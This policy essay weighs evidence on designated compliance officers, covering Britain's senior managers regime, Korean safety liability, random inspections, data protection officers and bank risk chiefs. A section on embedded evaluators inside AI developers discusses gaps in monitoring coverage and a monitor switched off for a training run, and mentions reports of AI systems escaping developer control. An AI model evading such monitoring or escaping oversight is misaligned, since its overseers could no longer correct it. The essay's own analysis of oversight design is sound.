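The UK created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in response to the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, and concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime has covered banks since March 2016, insurers fully since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

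The regime makes it hard for a firm to leave a responsibility unassigned. The rules list the most senior roles, such as chief executive, head of finance and chair of the risk committee, and a regulator must approve each person before they take one on. The firm must also assign the prescribed responsibilities, including those for its culture, outsourcing and treatment of whistleblowers, to these managers. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm draws up a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. Below the senior managers is a larger group of staff who can do serious damage, and the firm itself must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs.

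The regulator can penalise a senior manager when something goes wrong in their area, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, for example, the PRA fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 for failing to properly oversee a supplier when the bank moved to a new computer system in 2018. Many customers lost access to their accounts. A compliance officer might have warned about the move, but the PRA penalised the executive who ran it. The head of compliance and the CRO count as senior managers too, so Britain kept its designated officers when it made executives liable.

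The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) is favourable. In its survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of PRA supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. In letters to firms, supervisors increasingly asked which senior manager would deal with a given risk.

These answers came from firms describing a regulator's policy to that regulator, and the PRA itself advised caution. Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered only around 120 firms, fewer than 10% of those under the regime. The sample size matters less than the firms' reason to please the PRA, since a well-chosen 120 firms can represent 1,500 fairly well, and surveying all 1,500 would not have removed that reason. The PRA's evaluation also cited an independent Banking Standards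 Board survey of bank employees, in which the share who agreed that their leaders take responsibility when things go wrong rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That is more persuasive, although the range of employees surveyed widened over the period and the survey had no comparison group outside the regime.

The records of what firms and regulators did are less impressive. Firms must notify the PRA when they discipline a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. The PRA received 16 such notices in about four and a half years. With about 7,850 senior manager posts, that is roughly one notice a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016, and the cases it had completed mostly concerned breaches of older standards. It had never formally rejected a candidate, although firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, some perhaps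 because they expected a refusal. Firms cut executives' bonuses after nearly 400 risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had led to any cuts beyond those its earlier pay rules already required.

The small number of notices could mean that managers behave well or that firms avoid reporting those who don't. The PRA called the number modest and recommended reminding firms of their duty to report. None of these figures shows whether banks became safer or treated customers better. The staggered start would have allowed a better test, such as a difference-in-differences study comparing banks with asset managers, which joined the regime almost four years later. The PRA made no such comparison because it looked only at firms it supervises.

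The government has since decided that the regime costs too much. It wants to halve the burden, according to HSF Kramer, a law firm. Most of the changes so far are administrative. Those in the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) took effect on 24 April 2026. A firm with an unexpected vacancy now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. Previously, it also needed the regulator's decision within that time. The stand-in must meet the senior managers' conduct standards in the meantime. The PRA has also cut its median approval time from 62 days to 28.

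In a second phase, the Treasury plans to go further by taking the annual certification of less senior staff out of primary legislation and letting firms fill some senior posts without prior approval, according to A&O Shearman's *HMT response to consultation feedback on reforming the SMCR* (2026). The bill had its first reading in the House of Lords in May 2026. Both phases keep the core idea that a named executive answers for each important area. The PRA says the regime is "widely regarded" as having made firms safer, but this describes its reputation and can't replace a study of outcomes.

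### South Korea threatens prison

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which took effect in January 2022, is much harsher. If a worker dies because management failed to set up a proper safety system, the responsible executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000), and the company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won. The Act first applied to workplaces with 50 or more employees and to large construction projects. Since January 2024, it has also applied to workplaces with at least five employees.

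The two-year gap provides a rough comparison group. South Korea's labour ministry publishes annual counts of workers killed in accidents that it investigates for possible safety violations:

| Year | Deaths at workplaces with 50 or more employees | Deaths at smaller workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 |
| 2022 | 256 | 388 |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 |
| 2024 | 250 | 339 |

Between 2021 and 2023, deaths fell by 4 (about 2%) at the larger workplaces, which the Act covered, and by 81 (about 19%) at the smaller ones, which it did not yet cover. The comparison suggests that the Act achieved nothing, but it is weak evidence. These are counts, not rates, so a slump in small building projects would reduce deaths without making any site safer. Small employers also knew that the Act would later cover them and may have prepared early. And a single disaster can distort a year's count, as in June 2024,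 when a fire at the Aricell battery factory killed 23 people. Even so, if the Act had frightened executives into running much safer workplaces, deaths at the larger ones should have fallen by more than 2%.

One explanation is that the threat was weaker in practice than in law. South Korea's National Assembly Research Service reported in 2025 that most of the roughly 1,250 cases since 2022 were still under investigation, and that courts had suspended most of the prison sentences they imposed. There have been exceptions, such as the 15-year sentence a court gave Aricell's chief executive in September 2025, by far the heaviest under the Act at the time.

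Another explanation is that companies found someone else to take the blame. The Act applies to the person who represents and runs the business or to someone of equivalent standing who is in charge of safety. Many large companies created the post of chief safety officer around the time the Act came in, and critics suspected they did so to protect the chief executive. The labour ministry responded that liability depends on who has the final say on safety staff and budgets, and that the title alone doesn't determine who is liable.

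Cases have differed on whether a chief executive can avoid liability because someone else was in charge. After a fatal explosion at the oil refiner S-Oil, prosecutors decided in 2023 that the chief safety officer, not the chief executive, was the responsible person, because the company had given that officer full authority over safety. They then cleared the safety officer as well. At Aricell, the chief executive argued that his son really ran the company, but the court rejected the argument. The S-Oil decision shows that appointing a safety officer can shield a chief executive. It does not show why companies make such appointments, since a company that sincerely wanted safer plants might also give a senior officer a large budget and final authority. Separate studies examine whether safety officers reduce injuries.

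### When the officer is the one at risk

A government can also make the compliance officer personally liable. The SEC does this rarely, and usually for serious misconduct or neglect. In a typical case, settled in July 2025, a former chief compliance officer at an investment adviser agreed to pay $40,000 for altering and filling in trade approval forms after the fact, then giving them to SEC examiners.

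Few people would defend that conduct, so the argument is about officers who were honest but did the job badly. Peirce, the former SEC commissioner, warned that charging CCOs for mere negligence could put people off compliance work. Such charges might also make those who stay less willing to help fix problems, because an officer who helps becomes partly responsible for the result. A nervous officer may prefer to send a memo and keep away. An officer who is charged may also have had no power to prevent the violation.

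The argument is plausible, but its main advocates are compliance officers and their lawyers, who would benefit from less liability. British experience offers some reassurance. Firms submitted 1,360 applications for senior manager posts in the year to September 2020, and the PRA reported that the initial nervousness had faded as people got used to the regime. It also heard concerns that cautious firms might choose candidates who resembled their predecessors. However, most British senior managers run a firm or part of one and are paid accordingly, so their willingness to accept liability is weak evidence that a compliance officer with a small budget and no veto would accept it too.

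India's rules for online platforms are more severe. Since 2021, a social media company with more than 5 million registered users in the country has had to appoint a chief compliance officer who is a senior employee and lives in India. An officer who fails to ensure that the platform takes the care the rules require can, after a hearing, be held liable in any proceedings, including criminal ones, over what users post.

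Critics call such provisions hostage-taking laws. A government that wants a platform to delete posts that criticize it may struggle to threaten executives in California, but it can easily arrest someone in Delhi. In September 2021, for example, Google and Apple removed an app that allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had built to coordinate votes against Russia's ruling party, after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff.

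The Russian case is also good evidence that personal liability changes what companies do. Two of the world's richest companies changed their conduct within days because their employees were in danger. But they did what the officials wanted, which had little to do with protecting the public. So the argument for personal liability depends heavily on the courts and on how clearly the law defines the offence. A vague duty to prevent harmful AI outputs, enforced against a local AI risk officer, would be open to the same abuse.

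### Inspections chosen at random

The evidence for outside inspection is much stronger, because California has in effect run an experiment. Its workplace safety agency randomly selects some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Because the selection was random, the comparison is not skewed by inspectors going where accidents have just happened.

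Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The cost figure is less certain because a few very expensive injuries account for much of the total. The researchers estimated that each inspection saved about $355,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. They found no sign that inspected employers lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

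Inspectors check employers' injury logs, so an inspection might lead employers to record more of their injuries. The researchers therefore used workers' compensation claims instead. An inspection could still prompt some workers to file claims, but then the true benefit would be larger than the estimate.

The experiment measured the benefit of adding an inspection to California's existing mandate, since every workplace in the study, inspected or not, already had to name someone responsible for safety. It therefore does not show that inspectors can replace designated officers. It does show that the mandate alone left considerable room to improve safety, at least at these employers, because a single inspection made such a difference.

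Penalties seem to matter as well. Haviland and colleagues (2012) studied manufacturers in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections that ended in a penalty reduced injuries that caused lost work time by 19% to 24% a year over the following two years. Inspections without a penalty had no clear effect, and neither kind clearly helped at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees. This evidence is weaker than California's because inspectors do not impose penalties at random. Penalized workplaces were probably in a worse state and had more room to improve.

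Evidence on the threat of inspection alone is more mixed, and many studies find that it has little effect on employers who have not been inspected. But the threat can work if employers hear about penalties against others nearby, which apparently influence them more than penalties that exist only in law. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied press releases that the federal safety agency issued when a penalty exceeded a certain amount. Using a regression discontinuity at that cutoff, he found that other workplaces nearby in the same industry had far fewer violations after a press release. He estimates that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

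### Evaluators inside AI companies

Several proposals from late 2026 would subject AI developers to more intensive inspection. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors stationed inside a company, with access to its models and staff. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for them in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, made them one of five principles for American legislation. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei wants the law to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to companies' safety practices and risk controls. He also wants mandatory testing and a government power to block the release or internal use of a dangerous model.

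Amodei wants a law because voluntary safety depends on every company taking part, and a single careless one could put the public at risk. He does not expect liability to solve this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that regulation should come "in addition to" existing liability for harm, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. That would avoid one of Krawiec's worries, that companies buy compliance programmes mainly to reduce their punishment.

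Outside testers ordinarily examine a finished model, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before the public sees it. Much of the risk also depends on things that a test of the model alone would miss, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do after an alarm. This argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, which tests AI models for signs of deception and has an interest in the idea because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

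On 7 December, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. It would strengthen SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, which mainly requires them to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. According to her summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any incident of the past year was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report. Most of what the public knows about AI systems escaping their developers' control is therefore what companies chose to disclose.

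AB 1's strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, and the state would assign evaluators to them. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger, and California's emergency services office could issue orders to contain it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems, so the details may change.

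Having the state choose the evaluators may be the most valuable part. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on pollution audits at industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so assigning the auditors may account for only part of the gain, but auditors who depended on the plants for work had been reporting what the plants wanted.

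AI companies have so far chosen their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models and will publish its findings. It also said evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has six people and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Some redaction is hard to avoid because a full account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, but it gives the company some control over what the public learns.

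Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the access fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

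Embedded evaluators could become symbolic in the same way as compliance officers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. An evaluator who can only write reports is in much the same position as a DPO, except for having an outside employer. The Pennsylvania results suggest that the consequences of a bad report also matter. A developer that ignores one risks embarrassment under the voluntary arrangements but could face an emergency order under AB 1.

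### Someone who knows where to look

Defenders of designated officers reply, with good reason, that problems at an AI developer are harder for outsiders to spot than those in a factory. A factory inspector can see that a saw has no guard. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a monitoring system that someone switched off for one training run, or a worrying test result in a chat between two engineers. Six outsiders cannot read everything a large company writes, so they need someone who knows which runs went badly and who worked on them, and who has a duty to tell them.

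Regulators already rely on insiders, including the German DPOs who consulted them before product launches. The British regime needs insiders too. Some firms told the PRA that a central team of experts had helped them implement the regime, and asking a firm who is responsible for a risk only helps a supervisor if the firm knows.

An officer who guides inspectors can also lead them away from a problem. If the officer's bonus depends on the next release, they might show evaluators the tidiest projects and answer only what they are asked. Embedded evaluators can partly guard against this by talking to other employees and comparing accounts. Their presence also gives the officer more influence, because they may later ask what warnings management received. An AI law could therefore require both officers and embedded evaluators, and make it an offence for executives to obstruct either.

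## Do data protection officers reduce privacy violations?

By 2023, more than 700,000 organisations in the European Economic Area had registered a data protection officer (DPO), according to *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. No published study appears to isolate the effect of DPOs on privacy violations. The main evidence is a few surveys, most of which questioned people with a stake in the answer.

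### What would count as an answer

To answer this, researchers would need to compare organisations that have a data protection officer (DPO) with similar ones that don't, and to count violations in a way that does not depend on the DPO. Most of the data that regulators hold does not meet the requirement for an independent count.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that loses personal data or exposes it to outsiders must usually report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Someone must first notice the breach and realise that the law requires a report, and that person is often the DPO. On average across countries, 88% of respondents to the EDPB's survey said their DPO took part in handling breaches. Because of this detection effect, organisations with a DPO may report more breaches than others even if they suffer fewer.

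Complaint counts have a similar problem, though the bias could go either way. A company must publish its DPO's contact details, so an unhappy customer may write to the DPO instead of the regulator, which lowers the official count without any change in how the company treats data. But a customer who gets a poor answer from the DPO may learn from it that they have a right to complain to the regulator, which would raise the count.

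Fines are too rare to be a good measure of whether DPOs reduce violations. noyb's *Data Protection Day* reports that 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities end in a fine. Suppose 1,000 companies without a DPO face 100 cases a year, and 1,000 similar companies with one face 50. At that rate, the first group would receive about 1.3 fines a year and the second about 0.65. A study of fines would almost certainly miss this difference, even though the DPOs had halved the number of cases.

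Tests from outside the organisation work better. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) examined 560 websites that asked visitors for consent to tracking and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. Some sites registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything. *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann, 2020) describes a four-year study in which researchers posed as ordinary users and requested copies of their own data from the makers of 225 mobile apps, as the GDPR entitles people to do. Neither study was designed to measure the effect of DPOs, but researchers could use either method to do so if they recorded which companies had one.

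The closest research on breaches is about board technology committees at American companies, not DPOs. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies with such a committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. Companies with young committees accounted for most of the difference. This could be the detection effect, or companies already in trouble may have been more likely to set up committees. A simple comparison of breach reports at companies with and without a DPO couldn't distinguish between these explanations either.

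### The conditions DPOs work in

The evidence on what the job is like is much better. In 2023, 25 data protection authorities jointly investigated the position of DPOs, most of them using a shared questionnaire. They contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 completed replies. About 14% of the replies (2,382) came from DPOs, and the rest came from the organisations that employ them. The EDPB warns that these organisations may have described their compliance more favourably than their DPOs would have.

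The EDPB calculated a percentage for each country and then took the mean or median of those percentages, so a country with a few replies counts as much as one with thousands. One authority processed 10 replies and another processed 10,257, well over half the total. Equal weighting prevents one country from dominating the averages, but they do not describe the typical European DPO.

Sixteen authorities surveyed organisations, seven surveyed DPOs and two surveyed both. The DPOs gave less favourable answers:

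| Average of national results | Replies from organisations | Replies from DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO is consulted on data protection issues all the time | 28% | 21% |
| The DPO always has enough information to do the job | 55% | 40% |
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 61% | 47% |

Part of the gap may come from differences between countries, because most authorities surveyed only one of the two groups. But the gap's direction is what one would expect if employers rate themselves too favourably. Even among the DPOs, few said their organisation followed their opinions poorly.

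Only 12 of 15,108 organisations admitted to having no DPO when the law required one. Some said they hired outside help when they thought they needed it, or that their DPO had left and they could not find another. The EDPB considers it highly unlikely that the true number is close to 12, since an organisation that ignores the duty is unlikely to tell its regulator, and several authorities contacted only DPOs already on their registers.

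Regulators that checked for themselves found more apparent non-compliance with the DPO rules. In 2020 the Irish authority identified 77 public bodies that might not be complying, and in May 2022 the French authority ordered 22 municipalities to appoint a DPO. Slovenia's authority found about 520 public bodies that had not told it who their DPO was. These bodies later supplied the information, and many may have had a DPO all along.

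Many DPOs have little time for the role. In the median country, 46% worked full time and about a third served several organisations at once. Several authorities worried that outside contractors were taking on too many clients. CEDPO's *DPO Survey 2024 Results Report*, from a confederation of European DPO associations, found that 42% of in-house DPOs worked only on data protection and a third spent less than half their time on it. Some 42% of DPOs had no support staff. Nearly half had no budget, and only 24% had one they could manage themselves.

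The two surveys differ on whether DPOs have enough resources. Across the four authorities that surveyed only private companies, an average of 91% of respondents to the EDPB's survey said the DPO had sufficient resources. In the CEDPO survey, 55% of DPOs said they needed more support. It probably matters a good deal that DPOs answered the CEDPO survey while mostly employers answered the EDPB's, though the samples differ in other ways too.

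Public bodies did worse. Across the six authorities that surveyed public bodies, an average of 66% of those respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient. Public bodies' DPOs were less likely to have a deputy (36%, against 56% in the private sector) or a budget (27% against 57%). Sceptics of mandates predict that organisations will take the post less seriously if they appoint an officer only because they must, and nearly all public bodies must have a DPO. The figures fit that prediction, but public bodies may just have less money. A better test would compare private companies that had to appoint a DPO with similar ones that chose to. About 14% of all respondents reported a voluntary appointment, which would be enough for this comparison.

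Some of the arrangements in the survey may break the law. The GDPR forbids an organisation to instruct its DPO on how to do the job, yet in the median country 14% of respondents said their DPO received such instructions. About 17% said the DPO took part in decisions about how the organisation processes data, and 33% said the DPO drafted or carried out impact assessments, which the organisation is supposed to do with the DPO's advice. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents placed the DPO in top management. These DPOs may have to judge their own decisions, the kind of conflict the CJEU addressed in *X-FAB Dresden*.

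DPOs' access to top management was uneven. On average, 17% of respondents did not expect the DPO to report to the highest level of management at all, although the GDPR requires a direct reporting line. The most common answer, given by 45%, was one or two reports a year. A DPO who reports that rarely will often be too late to influence a product launch, unless they can raise urgent concerns between reports.

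In the median country, only 35% of respondents said they always documented their reasons for rejecting the DPO's advice. This weakens the argument that written warnings restrain managers, since a regulator would have fewer records to review later.

The EDPB nevertheless called the results encouraging. Its press release on the findings, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), said that most of the DPOs questioned had the skills and means to do the job and that organisations followed their opinions "quite well". That wording makes the answers sound more authoritative than they are, since most came from employers. Ten national authorities had a broadly positive impression, while four judged awareness and compliance to be low or insufficient. Authorities that questioned a small number of organisations in formal investigations also received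 more favourable answers about compliance than those that ran large anonymous surveys, possibly because respondents who knew that the regulator could act on their answers were more careful about what they admitted.

The questionnaire did not cover violations of the rest of the GDPR, such as unlawful tracking or poor security. It also omitted each organisation's size and the kinds of data it handled, so researchers could not use the replies to fairly compare organisations with well-supported DPOs to those with neglected ones.

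### Widespread violations, according to insiders

For its *DPO survey*, published in January 2024, the campaign group noyb asked more than 1,000 privacy professionals, many of them DPOs, to imagine a data protection authority visiting an average company that handles user data. Of those who answered, 74.4% thought the authority would find "relevant violations".

Max Schrems, noyb's honorary chairman, said such a figure would be unimaginable for tax law or fire safety. He may be right, but this is a guess until someone asks tax advisers and fire safety officers the same question. Large companies handle personal data in hundreds of ways, so a determined inspector could probably find a relevant violation at most of them.

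Among respondents, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. The second figure is consistent with Johnson's finding on press releases about safety penalties. Respondents also described resistance inside their companies, particularly from sales and marketing departments. These answers suggest that officers know what is wrong but have trouble getting it fixed, and that more frequent fines from the regulator would make this easier.

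noyb presented the answers on fines under the claim that more fines bring more compliance. They are really opinions about what would persuade a company's managers, from people who have to argue with those managers. Someone in that position may well be right, but noyb did not compare violations at companies that had been fined with violations at others.

noyb recruited respondents through its own social media accounts and its newsletter on GDPR enforcement, so people who share its concerns were more likely to take part. noyb, a non-profit in Vienna, also has a strong interest in the result because it has long argued that authorities enforce the law too weakly. It has filed around 800 cases against companies such as Google and Amazon, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

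noyb (2026) defended its choice of respondents when it ran a later survey in the same way. Because DPOs have a legal duty to work on compliance from within, it considered them the best source of an accurate and neutral view. They certainly see things that outsiders miss. Whether they are neutral is less clear, since a DPO gains influence if managers believe that violations are common and fines likely.

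Even if the 74.4% is accurate, it does not show whether DPOs reduce violations, because we do not know what the figure would have been without them. DPOs have helped considerably if it would have been 95%, but achieved almost nothing if it would have been 75%. Some of the average companies that respondents had in mind may have had no DPO, and others may have had one who prevented dozens of violations and missed a few. The figure is still hard to reconcile with the strongest claims for the mandate. The GDPR had applied for more than five years by the time of the survey, and most respondents, who were close to the problem, thought a typical company was still breaking it in ways that mattered.

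### Benefits as DPOs see them

The most favourable evidence comes from France. In January 2024, AFPA, a vocational training body, surveyed 3,625 DPOs for the labour ministry. The French data protection authority, CNIL, then analysed the answers for signs that a DPO is good for business. CNIL's *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025) concludes that the role is often profitable, especially at companies that see compliance as an opportunity.

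The CNIL looked at four possible benefits of having a DPO: winning contracts, avoiding fines, avoiding data breaches and managing data more efficiently. 42% of DPOs said their role helped the company win tenders, rising to 50% among those whom colleagues regularly consulted. This is plausible, because customers who hand over personal data want some assurance that the supplier will look after it. But a DPO in name only can provide that assurance, so a DPO who helps win contracts does not necessarily reduce violations.

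The CNIL used principal component analysis, which condenses answers to many questions into a few underlying scales. Two scales captured most of the pattern, the size of the company and whether it saw compliance as an opportunity or a constraint. DPOs at larger companies, and at companies that saw compliance as an opportunity, were more likely to say they could prevent fines and breaches. DPOs who felt able to do their job fully also tended to work at companies that saw compliance as an opportunity.

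The CNIL argues from this that having more time makes DPOs better able to ensure compliance, so spending on a DPO brings a return. However, the method only shows which answers tend to go together. A company that already cares about privacy may give its DPO more time and also secure its data better for other reasons, such as having a good security team. A DPO who enjoys the job may also rate everything about it more highly, including their own usefulness, which alone would link good working conditions to perceived benefits.

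The CNIL also interviewed ten DPOs. One said that after phishing training, the share of employees who clicked on suspicious links fell from 21% to 5%. Another, at a company with revenue of €150 million, said that complying with the GDPR had saved €400,000 in server costs, because the law discourages companies from keeping data they do not need. The phishing result is the closest the French evidence comes to a measured change in conduct, but it has no comparison group, and a company could provide the training without a DPO. France's association of DPOs proposed all ten interviewees, and it had little reason to choose members whose employers ignored them.

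The whole survey has the same problem, because it relies on DPOs to judge whether DPOs prevent violations. They may be right that they do, but they would rarely say otherwise, and even an honest DPO cannot easily know what would have happened without them. The CNIL imposed 87 fines in 2024, so the great majority of the companies in the survey would have avoided a fine whatever their DPO did.

DPOs are much more reliable on their working conditions, because they know how many hours they have, whether they have an assistant and when they last met the board. The EDPB, CEDPO and French surveys are therefore useful evidence that many DPOs are part-time, under-resourced or too far from top management. Any bias probably makes employers' accounts too favourable. But none of these surveys, nor noyb's, compared conduct at similar organisations with and without a DPO, so they can't show whether DPOs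 reduce violations.

### Germany's plan to drop its own duty

This gap has become more important because Germany, which required DPOs long before the GDPR did, wants to relax its own requirement. Besides the cases the GDPR covers, German law requires a private organisation to appoint a DPO if at least 20 of its people regularly work on the automated processing of personal data. The threshold was ten people until November 2019. The requirement covers many medium-sized companies whose core business has little to do with data.

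On 4 December 2025, the chancellor and the heads of the German states decided to abolish this national duty for private organisations and rely on the GDPR's own rule. In July 2026 the governing coalition went further. Dachwitz's *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* (2026) reported plans to centralise supervision and give small and medium-sized companies, 99% of German companies according to the headline, blanket exemptions from data protection rules. Germany cannot exempt them from the GDPR on its own, because the GDPR is EU law. In December 2026, de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on a German data protection law blog, accused the federal interior ministry of removing the duty to appoint a DPO while keeping quiet about the consequences.

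The main association of German DPOs, the BvD, disputes politicians' claim that the change would cut red tape. Its *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025) points out that a company that dismisses its DPO must still meet every other obligation in the GDPR. Managers would have to take over the work and buy legal advice, which the association expects to cost more. It also expects many smaller companies to give up their DPO to save money, and security to suffer, because the DPO is often the only person in a medium-sized company who knows much about protecting data.

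The legal point is correct, and it weakens the case for the change as a way to reduce paperwork. DPOs mostly blame the documentation. PPC Land reported that in a later noyb survey of 510 DPOs in July 2025, respondents wanted less paperwork but generally did not think the European Commission's plans to simplify the GDPR would provide it.

The predictions about cost and security are much less certain. BvD objects that nobody has shown that abolishing DPOs reduces bureaucracy, but it offers no measurements either, and its members would lose work if companies no longer had to appoint DPOs. A company whose DPO is a contractor nobody consults would save money and do little harm by dropping the contract, but a company whose DPO is the only person checking that the customer database has a password could lose far more than it saves. Without outcome data, the German government cannot know which kind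 is more common among the companies it wants to exempt.

### A study that would settle it

Researchers could use the repeal to answer this question if they start collecting data before it takes effect. They would compare companies that must have a DPO only because of the 20-person rule with similar companies just below the threshold, which the rule has not covered since 2019. German authorities' registers would show which companies had a DPO at the start and which later gave theirs up.

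To measure the outcome, software could visit each company's website every month and record whether it tracks visitors before they consent. At a smaller sample of companies, volunteers who are customers could request their personal data, and researchers could score the replies for speed and completeness. Scans for badly outdated software on public servers would test BvD's prediction about security. None of these measures depends on the DPO to find or report a problem.

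A difference-in-differences comparison would then show the effect of the mandate. Suppose unlawful tracking rises by 3 percentage points at the companies the repeal releases and by 1 point at the smaller ones. Removing the duty would have added 2 points. If 40% of the released companies dropped their DPO because of the repeal, and the others carried on as before, losing a DPO would have added 5 points at the companies that dropped one (2 ÷ 0.4).

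If about half of all websites break the rule, a simple comparison would need roughly 10,000 companies in each group to reliably detect an effect of 2 percentage points. A sample that large is feasible for automated website checks, but not for requests that volunteers have to write. The study should also run for several years, because a company may keep using the policies and consent banner that its former DPO set up.

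The 20-person threshold counts people who regularly process data, not all employees, and companies seldom publish that number. Researchers would have to ask companies for it before the repeal, while they still have to calculate it. Companies near the threshold may have undercounted to avoid appointing an officer, which would make comparisons between companies on either side less reliable. Researchers could also test the effect of officers by comparing archived copies of websites from before and after the threshold rose from ten people to 20 in 2019. These archives can show whether a website tracked visitors, but not how the company answered requests for data.

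The biggest threat to measuring the effect is that Germany may change several rules at once. If small companies lose their DPO and gain exemptions from other duties on the same day, either change could explain a rise in tracking. The government could avoid this by ending the duty to appoint a DPO some time before it changes the other rules. It could also exempt companies in two waves a couple of years apart and choose the first wave by lottery. The companies still waiting would then be a fair comparison group, and the delay would mean little more for them than keeping a DPO for another two years.

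## Do compliance and risk chiefs reduce misconduct and risk?

American banking law has already created a test of chief risk officers (CROs) much like the one Germany's repeal might create for data protection officers. After the 2008 financial crisis, large banks were required to have a CRO. Most already did, so researchers could study what changed at the few that had to appoint one. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that a CRO, or a risk committee on the board, changed how much risk banks took.

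The evidence on chief compliance officers (CCOs) is weaker because most of it compares companies that chose their own arrangements. Data are also scarce, because American companies do not have to report details of their compliance work and few volunteer them (Armour, Garrett and colleagues, 2020, *Board Compliance*). Researchers therefore often have to rely on surveys.

### Banks that had to catch up

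The Dodd-Frank rules required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a CRO. The larger banks had until 1 January 2015 to comply, and the others had until 1 July. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied banks that were subject to the rules. They compared banks that had no risk committee when the Act became law in July 2010 (the treated group) with banks that already had one, and did the same separately for CROs. The treated banks presumably made their appointments because they had to, which addresses much of the concern that a bank may hire a CRO because it plans to take more risk.

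Using only banks subject to the rules also helps separate the rules' effect from the effects of the Act's other provisions, such as stress tests and limits on banks' trading for their own profit. Those provisions applied to both groups, and if they affected both equally, their effects cancel out in a difference-in-differences comparison.

Because the deadline was long, a bank might not appoint its first CRO until 2014. Counting 2011, 2012 and 2013 as "after" the mandate would have diluted any effect, since the bank had no CRO in those years. The researchers therefore dropped the years between the passage of the Act and each bank's compliance. For a bank that set up its committee in 2012, they compared 2010 and earlier with 2013 onwards.

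Their main measure of risk was the day-to-day volatility of a bank's share price. They also looked at the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days, the estimated chance of default, the use of derivatives and the share of loans that had gone bad. The data ran from 2005 to 2018.

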